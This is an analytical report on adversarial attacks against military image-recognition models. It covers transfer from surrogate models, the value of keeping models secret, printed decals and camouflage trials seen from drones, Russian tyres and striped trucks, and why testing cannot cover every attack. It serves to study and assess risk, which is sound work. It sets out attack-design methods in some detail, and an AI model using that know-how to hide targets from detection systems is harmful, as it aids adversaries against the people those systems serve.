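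Part of the variation comes from how researchers run the tests. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that the common practice of using a single undefended surrogate can exaggerate transfer, and that success rates drop substantially under other test procedures. Fenaux and colleagues find that designing attacks on ordinary surrogates, as researchers usually do, can instead make attacks on defended models look up to 3.7 times weaker than they are.

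Researchers also disagree about which surrogates work best. Fenaux and colleagues found that ordinary surrogates worked far better against ordinary targets, while *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that surrogates trained on adversarial examples worked better against both ordinary and adversarially trained targets. The second study allowed changes four times as large to photographs from the same collection, which may explain the difference.

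### Secrecy as a defence

Keeping a model secret protects it less when attacks built on other models transfer to it easily. In RAND's experiment, complete secrecy kept the defender's accuracy 10 percentage points higher. In the tests by Mamede and colleagues, it cut the success rate of a typical attack from nearly 100% to 20% or less. Secrecy therefore protects an unusual model much better than one that resembles the models an attacker could download.

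Hiding a model's special training or other protection against attacks may achieve very little. Fenaux and colleagues studied whether a defender should reveal such protection. They tested nine attacks on 181 models and treated the results as a game in which each side chooses between an ordinary and a defended model. The table shows the target's error rate under one of the attacks on CIFAR-10.

| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
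|---|---|---|
| Attack designed on an ordinary surrogate | 85.6% | 15.7% |
| Attack designed on a defended surrogate | 29.8% | 29.5% |

A defended target makes fewer errors whichever surrogate the attacker picks, so the defender should choose it. The attacker can work this out and will use a defended surrogate, so the target's error rate is 29.5% whether or not the defender announces the choice. In some of the other games, the defender did better by occasionally using an ordinary model so that the attacker couldn't be sure which one it faced, but the gain from secrecy was at most about 1 percentage point.

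RAND tested two ways to protect a model whose details might leak, one of which was to keep spare models. The defender splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each, uses one and replaces it if an enemy steals its parameters. The enemy's attack is then designed for the wrong model. But each model is weaker because it learns from less data. Under an attack by someone who knew nothing about the target, a model trained on all the data was 18% accurate, while three models each trained on a third of the data were 10–12% accurate.

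Spare models give better expected accuracy under attack than a single model only if the chance of theft, *q*, is above about 0.7. A single model's expected accuracy is 18 − 10*q* percent, because theft lowers it from 18% to 8%. With spares, it stays at about 11%, assuming that the defender notices the theft at once. Zhang and colleagues likewise advise using spares only when theft is very likely.

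The other method was to scramble each picture before the model processed it, for example by shuffling the pixels in a secret way. This made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model, but it reduced the model's accuracy by 20% even with no attack. Networks of this type rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels, and shuffling breaks up those patterns. An attacker who learned the shuffle could also build it into a surrogate.

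### Captured equipment, suppliers and public data

Secrecy is hardest to keep for models on drones and munitions, because some of these will come down intact on enemy ground. If the storage is poorly protected, the enemy may be able to copy the parameters and the secret shuffle. Even if it can't, it can still show the camera patterns and watch how the device responds. The operator can't limit the number of these queries or even know about them. A model that runs only in a distant data centre doesn't have this problem.

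If a company builds several products on the same pretrained component, an enemy who captures one of them gains a good surrogate for the rest. Buying from several suppliers protects a force better only if those suppliers don't all start from the same public component. The buyer may not know whether they do unless the contract requires each supplier to disclose it.

Public data make surrogates easier to build. Fenaux and colleagues describe training data as typically public, but military data are less often so. Lemeire and colleagues note that radar images are expensive to collect and that many operational collections are confidential. An enemy without them would have to gather and label its own, which takes time and money even if the resulting attack is nearly as strong. RAND therefore advises the Pentagon to protect its parameters and training data, but also to weigh the cost of doing so,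 since knowing these details gave the attacker only a minor advantage in RAND's experiment.

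## Do these attacks work outside the laboratory?

Printed and painted patterns have fooled vision models in several physical trials, mostly at short range and against a detector the attacker knew. The effect usually fades quickly with distance. In the war in Ukraine, Russia has put tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks, apparently to confuse machine vision, but nobody seems to have published measurements of whether this works.

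### What happens to a pattern on the way to the model

A pattern can affect a model only if the camera records enough of its detail. The width of an object in an image, in pixels, is roughly

*w* = *fL* / *d*

where *L* is the object's real width, *d* is its distance from the camera and *f* is the focal length of the lens, expressed in pixels. The simulated camera in the decal study by Shrestha and colleagues has a focal length of about 711 pixels. A decal two metres wide therefore covers about 71 pixels from 20 metres away, 36 from 40 metres and 24 from 60 metres. The decal's design is a grid of 256 by 256 small cells, so at 40 metres each image pixel blends about seven cells in each direction. Any part of the attack that depends on finer detail disappears.

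The table shows how often a printable decal made SegFormer-B0 miss a vehicle that it had detected without the decal. SegFormer-B0 was one of the two models used to design the decal. The height figures include only views from almost straight above.

| What varied | Range | Vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 19–30 m | 69.1% |
| | 30–40 m | 18.2% |
| | 40–50 m | 6.7% |
| | 50–63 m | 3.6% |
| Angle from vertical | 0–10° | 28.9% |
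| | 30–40° | 7.4% |
| | 60–70° | 0% |
| Time of day | Morning | 17.4% |
| | Midday | 11.8% |
| | Evening | 10.8% |

An ordinary decal of the same size had almost no effect on this model, so the decline comes from the optimised pattern losing its effect. Part of the drop with angle occurs because the researchers optimised the decal only for views within 8 degrees of vertical. Each height range contains 55 to 68 views of three vehicles, so the exact percentages matter less than the trend. The simulation used only clear weather, which may be why light made less difference than height or angle.

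Printing weakens an attack less than one might expect, at least if the attacker plans for it. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, which came out on average 46% less vivid than requested. They then compared decals restricted to printable colours with decals that used an ordinary digital palette. The printable decals hid 77.5% of vehicles from DeepLabv3, compared with 65.5% for the others, but only 43% from CLIPSeg, compared with 55%. The researchers tested two explanations for this pattern and rejected both. A stricter set of limits, which also covered fine detail and how far the decal could depart from an ordinary cargo marking, weakened the attack much more. With a smaller decal, these limits cut the success rate against SegFormer-B0 from 4.2% to 0.1%.

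Motion can blur a pattern, and it constantly changes the viewing angle and distance. The simulated camera in the decal study stands still, so its images contain no motion blur. In RAND's trial, both the drone and the Jeep moved, but RAND did not measure the effect of motion separately.

### RAND's drone trial

RAND's digital patches cut detection to nearly zero, but the printed ones stopped working above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), even though the researchers gave the attacker several advantages. The researchers had complete knowledge of all three models, included a patch designed to work at different sizes, and tried placing patches on the ground along the Jeep's route. Two of the models had been trained on satellite images of urban areas, not desert, which should have made them easier to confuse.

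The trial is good evidence that an attack that succeeds on a computer won't necessarily work in a real scene, but it is weaker evidence for any particular height limit. Zhang and colleagues show examples of the printed patches working and failing but give no overall miss rate. They compared the patched Jeep with a bare one, not with a Jeep carrying an ordinary board of the same size, so some of the effect at low altitude could have come from covering part of the vehicle. They also used only one vehicle and one site.

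Zhang and colleagues argue that a real attacker would need patches at least the size of a football field, because surveillance aircraft look from much farther away than the drone in their experiment. Their drone was about 1,300 feet from its target, whereas they describe an aircraft at 25,000 feet viewing a target 250 kilometres away. With the same camera, a patch would have to be about 630 times as wide to cover the same number of pixels. But no air force would use that camera at 250 kilometres, because it couldn't make out a vehicle at that distance. With a longer lens, both the vehicle and the patch would cover more pixels, so the football-field estimate probably overstates the patch size an attacker would need.

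In RAND's trial, the models could still find the Jeep at heights where the pattern had blurred away, so the pattern needed more pixels to disturb a detector than the detector needed to find the vehicle. That puts the attacker at a disadvantage whatever lens the camera uses. An approaching drone's camera also first captures the vehicle from a distance, where a detailed pattern is weakest. Bold shapes, such as broad stripes over a whole truck, should remain visible from farther away, though they may disturb the model less even when seen clearly.

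### One detection every 3.3 seconds

A pattern on a moving vehicle must fool the detector in nearly every frame of a video. Zhang and colleagues generously assume an attack that works in 99% of frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector still finds the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 46 metres in that time, and Zhang and colleagues think good software could build an accurate track from these detections.

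The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated, but they probably are correlated. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same vehicle from the same angle in the same light. If the pattern works in one, it will probably work in the next. In the decal simulation, success depended heavily on height and angle, and both change gradually during a flight. For the same reason, Shrestha and colleagues do not treat repeated views of one parked vehicle as independent observations when calculating error margins.

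If the attack instead succeeds or fails for a whole second at a time, the detector still finds the vehicle in 1% of frames, but the operator's experience is very different.

| | Every frame independent | One-second blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Frames in which the detector finds the vehicle | 1% | 1% |
| Average wait for a detection | 3.3 seconds | About 100 seconds |
| Chance of no detection in 10 seconds | 5% | 90% |
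| Chance of no detection in a minute | About 1 in 70 million | 55% |

If failures cluster like this, a drone that passes overhead for ten seconds will usually miss the vehicle, but one that circles for several minutes will probably detect it clearly for a full second.

Clustering can also help the defender. Many designers would not let a single frame trigger an alarm, because a camera produces 108,000 frames an hour, and a false detection in just one frame in 10,000 would cause about 11 false alarms an hour. If the software instead requires two detections in a row, the average wait for such a pair is more than five and a half minutes when errors are independent from frame to frame. When errors come in one-second blocks, the wait stays at about 100 seconds, because every detection lasts for 30 frames.

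The 3.3-second figure is therefore not a reliable prediction for any real system. RAND's broader argument still holds, because a 99% success rate is far higher than any reported in trials of printed patterns on vehicles.

### A test that found no transfer

Shrestha and colleagues also tested a printed decal on two die-cast model vehicles. They photographed each model with and without the decal from the same position, under three kinds of lighting. By the formula above, a small model seen from close up fills as many pixels as a real vehicle seen from farther away, so each photograph corresponds to a full-scale height. Of the 24 pairs, 21 fell within the range of heights used in the simulation. The detector found the vehicle in every photograph from those 21 pairs, with or without the decal.

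No successes in 21 attempts does not mean that the true success rate is zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>21</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/21</sup> = 0.133

so the test rules out rates above about 13.3% at the usual level of confidence. The simulated rate for views from almost straight above was 12.1%, just below this limit. If the real rate were the same as the simulated one, 21 straight failures would still happen about 7% of the time. The test did not detect any transfer from simulation to print, but it was too small to show that the printed decal worked less well than the simulated one.

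Even the 13.3% limit may be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions and photographs from the same position are not fully independent. If each position counts as one attempt, the same formula gives a limit of about 35%. Shrestha and colleagues group the photographs by position when they analyse the detector's scores, but not when they calculate the 13.3%.

The choice of detector also made success unlikely. The researchers ran the photographs through RetinaNet, on which the optimised decal had little more effect than an ordinary one even in simulation. The test is therefore weak evidence about models such as DeepLabv3, where the simulated effect was large. The decal worked in only one pair of photographs, one of the three taken from closer than the simulated range, where the detector's score fell from 0.57 to 0.36. That fits the trend with height, but one success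 is not enough to estimate how often the decal would work.

Shrestha and colleagues write that nobody should cite the limit they report as a finding about full-size vehicles outdoors. They photographed scaled-down vehicles indoors and on a driveway, always from nearly overhead, which doesn't reproduce haze, full-size surfaces or a moving aircraft.

They note that two other studies, one by Woo and Lee and one by Hartnett and others, found physical attacks weaker than digital ones. Hartnett also worked on RAND's trial, so the second study may not be independent evidence.

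### Trials in which patterns worked

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, by Du and colleagues, reports the main positive result for real cars seen from above. According to a summary by Shrestha and colleagues, Du's team made patches, installed them on and near cars, accounted for distance and the atmosphere, and found that the attack carried over to the physical world. The summary gives no success rate and mentions no control pattern.

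In the physical results that Woo and Lee reproduce, a printed patch lowered the detector's score for a car when the camera was about 60 metres up. This is twice the height at which RAND's patches stopped working, but the cameras and patches differed, and a detector may still detect a car after its score drops.

Newer attacks cover the whole surface of a vehicle or person instead of adding a flat patch. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, optimised a camouflage pattern over many simulated views and lighting conditions, giving extra weight to the conditions in which it worked worst. They printed it as stickers for a 1:24 scale model of an Audi Q5 and took about 1,200 photographs from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres at full scale. The average precision of YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, fell from 91% without the camouflage to 28% with it.

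The comparison with an unpainted car does not show how much any colourful pattern would have reduced precision. Lou and colleagues did not report a random pattern, but they tested five older camouflage designs on the model car. One left the detector's precision at 83%, which suggests that a strange pattern is not enough by itself. The best older design reduced precision to 33%, and the new method reduced it by about 4 percentage points more. The paper reports a 6-point improvement because it compares the new method with a slightly weaker design.

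Lighting mattered more here than in the decal simulation. One older design reduced the detector's precision to 23% in normal light but only to 82% in low light. The new pattern was more consistent, reducing precision to between 18% and 36% across three lighting conditions.

Lou and colleagues ran their physical test only on the detector they had designed the pattern for. In their simulated tests, the attack transferred much less well to two more capable models. Precision fell from 90% to 74% on DINO and from 94% to 67% on GLIP, compared with a fall from 53% to 2% on YOLOv3. An army facing an unknown detector should therefore expect a weaker effect than in the toy-car test.

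Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, came closer to military conditions in one respect by filming a person outdoors from a real drone. The person wore a shirt and trousers with an optimised pattern in typical camouflage colours, and moved as the drone's distance and viewpoint changed. They describe the pattern as effective against five detectors, but give the outdoor success rates only in a chart and report no comparison with ordinary clothes. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how often the detectors would have missed the person anyway.

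In digital tests, the same clothing fooled the detector used to design it 93% of the time and other models 40% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Yan and colleagues trained the pattern on views from 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, so it is better suited to fooling a low, distant drone than one directly overhead.

| Trial | Physical target | Distance | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
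| Zhang and colleagues | Moving Jeep | Up to 400 feet in height | Bare Jeep | Worked at about 100 feet, not above |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Two model vehicles | Equivalent to 12–49 m | Bare models | 0 of 21 within the simulated range |
| Lou and colleagues | Model car | Equivalent to 5–12 m | Bare car and older designs | Precision fell from 91% to 28% |
| Yan and colleagues | Moving person | Varied | Other designs, only in digital tests | Described as effective on five detectors |

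None of these four trials physically tested a random pattern of the same size for comparison. In the decal simulation, an ordinary decal accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the raw success rate against object detectors, so omitting this comparison can make an attack look far better than it is. The heat-camera patches described earlier also worked in physical trials, but mostly within 8 metres. RAND's researchers reproduced many published attacks but failed to reproduce some, and suspected that some results in the literature were "cherry-picked examples".

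### Tyres, ship paint and striped trucks

The public evidence on the three best-known Russian examples of battlefield deception indicates what the Russians probably intended, but it does not show whether the deception worked against real weapons.

In 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres on their wings and fuselages. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tyres were meant to confuse weapons that compare sensor images with stored ones, though some observers thought they might protect the aircraft from drones. At about the same time, Ukraine had begun using a version of its Neptune missile that reportedly homes in on its target with an infrared camera.

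Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a public discussion in September 2024 that when a plane has tyres on its wings, many computer vision models "have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone treats this as confirmation of Russia's purpose. Her remark shows that a senior official believed the method could work, but she described a general weakness in vision models and gave no test results. The Ukrainian missiles may not have used a trained model, since software can also match images by older methods.

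The evidence on ships is thinner. The War Zone wrote in 2024 that some warships in Russia's Black Sea fleet had received new paint in 2023 that "seemed similarly intentioned". In 2026 the outlet, now called TWZ, stated that the ships had received shading to break up their outlines for the same purpose. Neither article cites a Russian statement or a test. Such paint could just as well be meant to confuse a person watching a camera feed. The original dazzle paint of 1917 made it harder for a submarine officer to judge a ship's range, course and speed through a periscope.

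In late May 2026, photographs began to appear of Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks with white patterns painted over dark green or black. The patterns are straight zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls, and they often continue over the wheels. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) quotes a Russian military blogger who said the paint was an attempt to confuse enemy drones' guidance systems. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, agreed that it was almost certainly meant to complicate drone targeting.

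Much of the expert comment on how the stripes might work comes from one article. *Zebra Trucks*, by Chapple, published by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL) on 4 June, reported that the paint could hide vehicles from Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks out of distribution, and Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy also said that unfamiliar patterns may reduce accuracy, as Euromaidan Press reports.

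The explanation is plausible, but neither expert described a test on a Ukrainian drone. The Radionavigation Laboratory, where Humphreys works, titled its note "Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones", a stronger claim than the note's evidence supports. Models also differ in how they react to unfamiliar markings, as the ordinary cargo marking in the decal simulation showed.

TWZ gives several reasons to doubt that the paint is useful. A striped truck is easier for a person to see than a green one, so the paint makes sense only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck themselves. It may not affect infrared cameras, especially at longer wavelengths. Ukrainian developers could also train a drone to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

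The paint would therefore be most useful while software is searching for targets by itself. Ukraine's Hornet drones can pick out possible targets for an operator to confirm or adjust, and Brave1, the country's defence innovation platform, says a human always authorises a strike. If the software misses a striped truck, the operator may never look at it, but an operator who is already watching the video could notice the truck because of its stripes.

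| Case | Presumed aim | Expert explanation | Published measurement of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres on bombers, from 2023 | Confuse weapons that match images | Vision models have difficulty recognising the aircraft | None found |
| Repainted warships, from 2023 | Break up the ship's outline | None specific to these ships | None found |
| Striped trucks, from May 2026 | Confuse software that recognises targets | The trucks look unlike the training images | None found |

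A count of destroyed trucks would not show whether the stripes work, because striped trucks may use different roads, travel at different times or have better protection than plain ones. Videos of strikes are also a biased sample, because they mostly show trucks that a drone found. A fair test would run the same drone software on plain and striped trucks in similar conditions. Ukrainian developers may well have done this, but they would have good reason to keep the results from Russia.

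### Have Ukrainian developers adapted?

The public evidence of adaptation is little more than one statement. A Brave1 spokesperson told RFE/RL that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukrainian developers were adapting their systems in response. Euromaidan Press repeats this, and a similar sentence from the Radionavigation Laboratory appears to come from the same interview. Developers would plausibly respond, but the statement includes no details about what they changed or whether detection improved.

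Humphreys estimated that retraining a classifier would take thousands of images of vehicles with dazzle paint. Developers can create some of these images on a computer instead of photographing thousands of trucks, and TWZ notes that they can train such systems quickly in a digital environment. Russia could then change the pattern again. Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a note from July, describes the contest as still under way. It also points out that people still fly battlefield drones remotely, which limits how much difference the paint could have made so far. There seem to be no later public figures on the paint's effect or on retraining.

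Whether a simple pattern is worth using depends on how quickly the other side responds. RAND's researchers estimate that a force can send out a software update within hours once it has a countermeasure. Noticing the attack is harder, and may depend on luck and on how often people check the results. Speaking about the tyres, Moore warned that if retraining takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the aircraft the next day. She wanted users near the front to be able to label new images and start the retraining themselves.

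Stripes on trucks are easy for the drones' developers to notice, because anyone who sees a photograph can tell that something has changed. If a less obvious pattern made the drones miss trucks, the developers might not find out for a long time.

### How serious is the risk?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. They argue that an attacker needs a lot of information, can't control the camera's distance or angle, and often has cheaper and more effective options than attacking a model. In the decal study, the attack's effect fell steeply with height, which supports the argument about the camera. But Zhang and colleagues' own digital test on small pictures weakens the argument about information, because the attack was only a little less damaging when the attacker knew nothing about the target model.

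The conclusion Zhang and colleagues reached in 2022 covers only surveillance from high altitude. They did not study decoys or attackers who break into a network and alter the data directly, and they warn that the risk could change as attacks improve.

Drones that attack at close range have since become common, which weakens the argument from distance. But the software on such a drone may start only after a person has found the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes the Russian Tyuvik, which its developers say can strike on its own once an operator has chosen the target. A pattern could still make the drone lose its lock in the last seconds, but none of the trials above tested that.

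In its description of the *SABER* programme, DARPA more cautiously calls the operational security risks of battlefield AI largely unknown. DARPA's statement covers many more kinds of attack than RAND's finding, so both can be right. Small printed patterns seem unlikely to hide a moving vehicle reliably from a high-flying camera. There is much less evidence about whole-vehicle paint seen from a low drone, and almost none about attacks on complete military systems in use.

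## Why can testers not try every attack?

Testers can try only a tiny share of the inputs a model might receive, so they test a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. This works fairly well for ordinary use, when the sample resembles what the system will later receive. But an enemy searches for inputs the sample missed, and no test plan can list everything an enemy might do.

### How many inputs there are

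A 64-by-64 greyscale image has 4,096 pixels, each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256<sup>4,096</sup>, or about 10<sup>9,864</sup>, such images. Nearly all of them look like static, so this number overstates the tester's task. But even if a tester starts with one photograph of a truck and lets each pixel only stay the same or move up or down by one grey level, there are 3<sup>4,096</sup>, or about 10<sup>1,954</sup>, possible images, and a person could not tell any of them from the original.

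A field tester can vary conditions such as height, angle, light, haze and background instead of pixels. Ten conditions at ten levels each give 10<sup>10</sup> combinations. Testing them all would take 317 years at one test a second, and a real test flight takes far longer than a second.

### Choosing tests carefully

Testers have long dealt with this problem by picking tests that stand for many others. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented test practices and describes the usual methods. In equivalence partitioning, the tester sorts inputs into classes that the system should handle alike and tries one from each class. In boundary value analysis, the tester concentrates on the edges between classes. A combinatorial design covers interactions among a few conditions at a time.

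Partitioning fails when a tester groups two inputs together but the system handles them differently. Richard and colleagues imagine a planning agent that proposes two changes. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester who samples one case from that class may miss the dangerous one. Two photographs of a truck from the same height and in the same light would also normally belong to one class, even if the truck in one of them carries an adversarial patch.

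Testing borderline cases finds ordinary errors better than adversarial ones. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied a controlled image task with a known boundary between the classes. The model's ordinary errors were mostly close to that boundary, on images that people also find harder. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When the study allowed only altered images that could have occurred in the task's own data, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and most of the rest were near the boundary. Testing borderline cases may therefore be more useful against an enemy who can only rearrange natural-looking scenes than against one who can add arbitrary patterns.

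Combinatorial designs save the most work. Any two of the ten field conditions have 100 combinations of levels, so covering all the combinations for every pair of conditions takes at least 100 tests. A standard construction based on the prime number 11 does it in only 11<sup>2</sup> = 121, because each test covers one combination for each of the 45 pairs of conditions. The same construction covers every combination of three conditions in 11<sup>3</sup> tests and of four in 11<sup>4</sup>. The table is based on a team being able to fly ten tests a day.

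| What the tests cover | Tests needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of any two conditions | 100 to 121 | 10 to 12 days |
| Every combination of any three | 1,000 to 1,331 | 100 to 133 days |
| Every combination of any four | 10,000 to 14,641 | 3 to 4 years |
| Every combination of all ten | 10 billion | 2.7 million years |

Two weeks of flying would thus reveal a model that fails whenever haze coincides with a low sun. But so few tests are enough only when a failure needs just a few conditions at once, and a gradient attack combines thousands of small changes. In the linear model described earlier, each of 10,000 pixels shifted the score by 0.0002. To raise the score from −1 to 0, an attacker has to move at least 5,000 pixels in the right direction together. Tests that cover every combination of three pixels guarantee a shift of only 0.0006.

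The tester also has to choose which levels of each factor to test. Ten levels may represent haze quite well, but ten can't represent all possible paint schemes.

### What a clean test record proves

If testers draw their tests at random, they can calculate how much a clean record proves, in the same way as for the printed decal. If a system fails on a share *p* of inputs, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which it would have only a 5% chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row:

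(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system passes every test, statisticians can estimate the upper limit of its failure rate, at 95% confidence, by dividing three by the number of tests. This is called the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure in those 30,000 tests raises the limit to about 1 in 6,300.

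The tests must be independent. A camera recording 30 frames a second during a flight collects 30,000 frames in about 17 minutes, but errors in neighbouring frames are correlated, so the flight is worth far fewer than 30,000 tests. The tests must also have the same mix of conditions as real use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, calls it a certainty that fielded models will meet conditions missing from their training data. Testers who draw on the same data will miss those conditions too.

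Engineers faced a version of this problem long before modern machine learning. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of about 10<sup>10</sup> hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concluded that testers can justify only fairly modest claims about software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability by statistical testing.

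A model that finds vehicles in images doesn't need to be nearly that reliable. Many users would accept one error in 10,000, and 30,000 independent tests are expensive but possible. In peacetime conditions, then, the required reliability is easier to test for a military image classifier than for flight-control software. But Butler and Finelli assumed that inputs arrive from the surroundings and that each has the same small chance of causing a failure. An enemy deliberately makes that chance vary, and Butler and Finelli noted that variation makes the problem harder.

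### Why the bound fails under attack

Random testing estimates the share of ordinary inputs on which the model is wrong. An attacker's success depends on a different quantity, the share of ordinary inputs that the attacker can turn into an error. If *x* is an input drawn from normal use, *D* is the mix of inputs in normal use and *A*(*x*) is the set of inputs that the attacker can make from *x*, the two quantities are

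*p* = P<sub>x∼D</sub>[the model is wrong on *x*]

*q* = P<sub>x∼D</sub>[the model is wrong on at least one member of *A*(*x*)]

The rule of three limits *p* but not *q*, because errors that random tests would almost never hit can still be close to nearly every input.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple test case. Each input was a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the points lay on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3, and a neural network had to tell which sphere each point was on. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. By the rule of three, its error rate was below about 1 in 7 million.

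The researchers then used projected gradient descent, moving the point back onto its own sphere after each step so that every altered point was an ordinary member of its class. In at most 1,000 steps from each starting point, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on the smaller sphere were 1.25 apart. A typical point was therefore much closer to an error than to any other point in such a sample.

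Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any model trained on this task. If a model is wrong on a share μ of the points on the smaller sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − μ)/√500. Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so this limit grows very slowly as errors become rarer.

| Error rate on random points | Greatest possible average distance to an error |
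|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |

Making errors 100,000 times rarer only about doubles the distance an attacker has to cover. This exact relationship holds only for the spheres. Real images don't fill their space evenly, and Malekzadeh Goradel's group found that theorems of this type may not apply to them. The search found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions, and one type of network learned the task perfectly with unlimited training data. The experiment shows that 20 million clean tests can't rule out errors close to a model's ordinary inputs, though it doesn't show that every model has them.

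*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that standard tests of agents trained by reinforcement learning are very inefficient at finding rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety.

If testers apply one attack to 30,000 randomly chosen images and it never works, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on that attack's success rate on such images. The bound does not apply to any other attack. The defended Go programs described earlier hardly ever lost to adversaries they had already faced, but they often lost to new ones.

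### Nobody can list what an opponent may do

A test needs a set of permitted changes to the input and a correct answer for each altered input. The changes are hard to list in advance, as Russia showed when it put car tyres on its parked bombers. In 2022, someone listing what might lie on a parked aircraft would probably have thought of snow, netting and canvas covers, but not tyres. The correct answer was clear, since a bomber with tyres on its wings is still a bomber. Testers can now add tyres to the list, but that doesn't help them predict what an adversary will use next.

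A tester can hardly make the list of attacks both precise and broad. "No pixel may change by more than 3%" is precise enough for a computer to search for the worst case, but it excludes putting tyres on an aircraft, which changes many pixels by a large amount. "Anything a ground crew can put on an aircraft" includes tyres, but a computer can't generate every example, so testers would again have to rely on their imagination.

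Listing every possible attack is even harder for language-model agents, because they choose some of their own inputs. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent may search databases and read documents while it works, so testers can fix the scenario and the available tools but not everything the agent will read. A document can pass a format check and still have harmful contents.

The correct answer can also be unclear. Reasonable people may disagree about whether a detector should report a burnt-out tank, an inflatable decoy or a truck with one wheel visible behind a tree. A planning agent may have several acceptable plans, and it can reach an acceptable result through a dangerous step. The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) describes deciding what requirements to test against as a fundamental and persistent challenge. Project Maven,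 the programme behind the Pentagon's early image-recognition tools, had no formal requirements for model performance. Its developers and users largely relied on agreeing that a model did well enough compared with existing non-AI methods.

Testers might shorten the list by leaving out attacks that an enemy is unlikely to manage, but it would be a mistake to leave one out just because the enemy doesn't have the model. In their chapter on technical risks, the National Academies ask testers to separate practical attacks from academic ones, and judge that attacks needing free access to a model are unlikely to be practical against well-protected systems. But they also warn that an attack designed on an easily available model may transfer to the protected one. For backdoors, they call testing against every possible trigger intractable.

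### Fixing failures does not show how many remain

If a tester finds 20 failures, the system has at least 20, but that count doesn't establish the maximum number of failures, which a security officer needs to know.

Two teams working independently can sometimes estimate the total number of failures in a system. If each finds 20 failures and 10 of them are the same, then each team seems to find about half of the failures, which suggests a total of about 40. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. But the method assumes that every failure is equally easy to find, so the estimate would still be 40 if another 1,000 failures appeared only under an attack method that neither team tried.

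Butler and Finelli also considered estimating the remaining failures by tracking the failure rate as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment they cite, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. Extending the trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability required of life-critical software, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Random tests tend to find the most frequent failures first, so the failures that remain take the longest to find this way. An attacker who searches with gradients, however, may find a very rare failure quickly.

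Repairing a learned model can also create new failures. Gilmer and colleagues started one network with settings that made no errors on the spheres, then continued training it in the usual way. Its average loss fell, but its worst-case loss rose sharply, and within 1,000 training steps the researchers could find adversarial examples again. Ordinary training aims to reduce the average loss, even if the model then performs much worse on a few inputs.

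### Were ordinary software and weapons ever tested completely?

Armed forces already rely on software, aircraft and radars that nobody has tested exhaustively. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible inputs, and a computer checking a billion a second would need 585 years to try them all. No air force has flown an aircraft through every possible manoeuvre in all possible weather, or tried a radar against every jammer that an enemy might build.

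The objection is correct that testers have always sampled and that enemies have always looked for what the tests missed. Hackers also break into conventional software with rare inputs that random testing would almost never produce. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the summary of the Air Force study, finds that the basic principles of systems engineering apply equally to AI.

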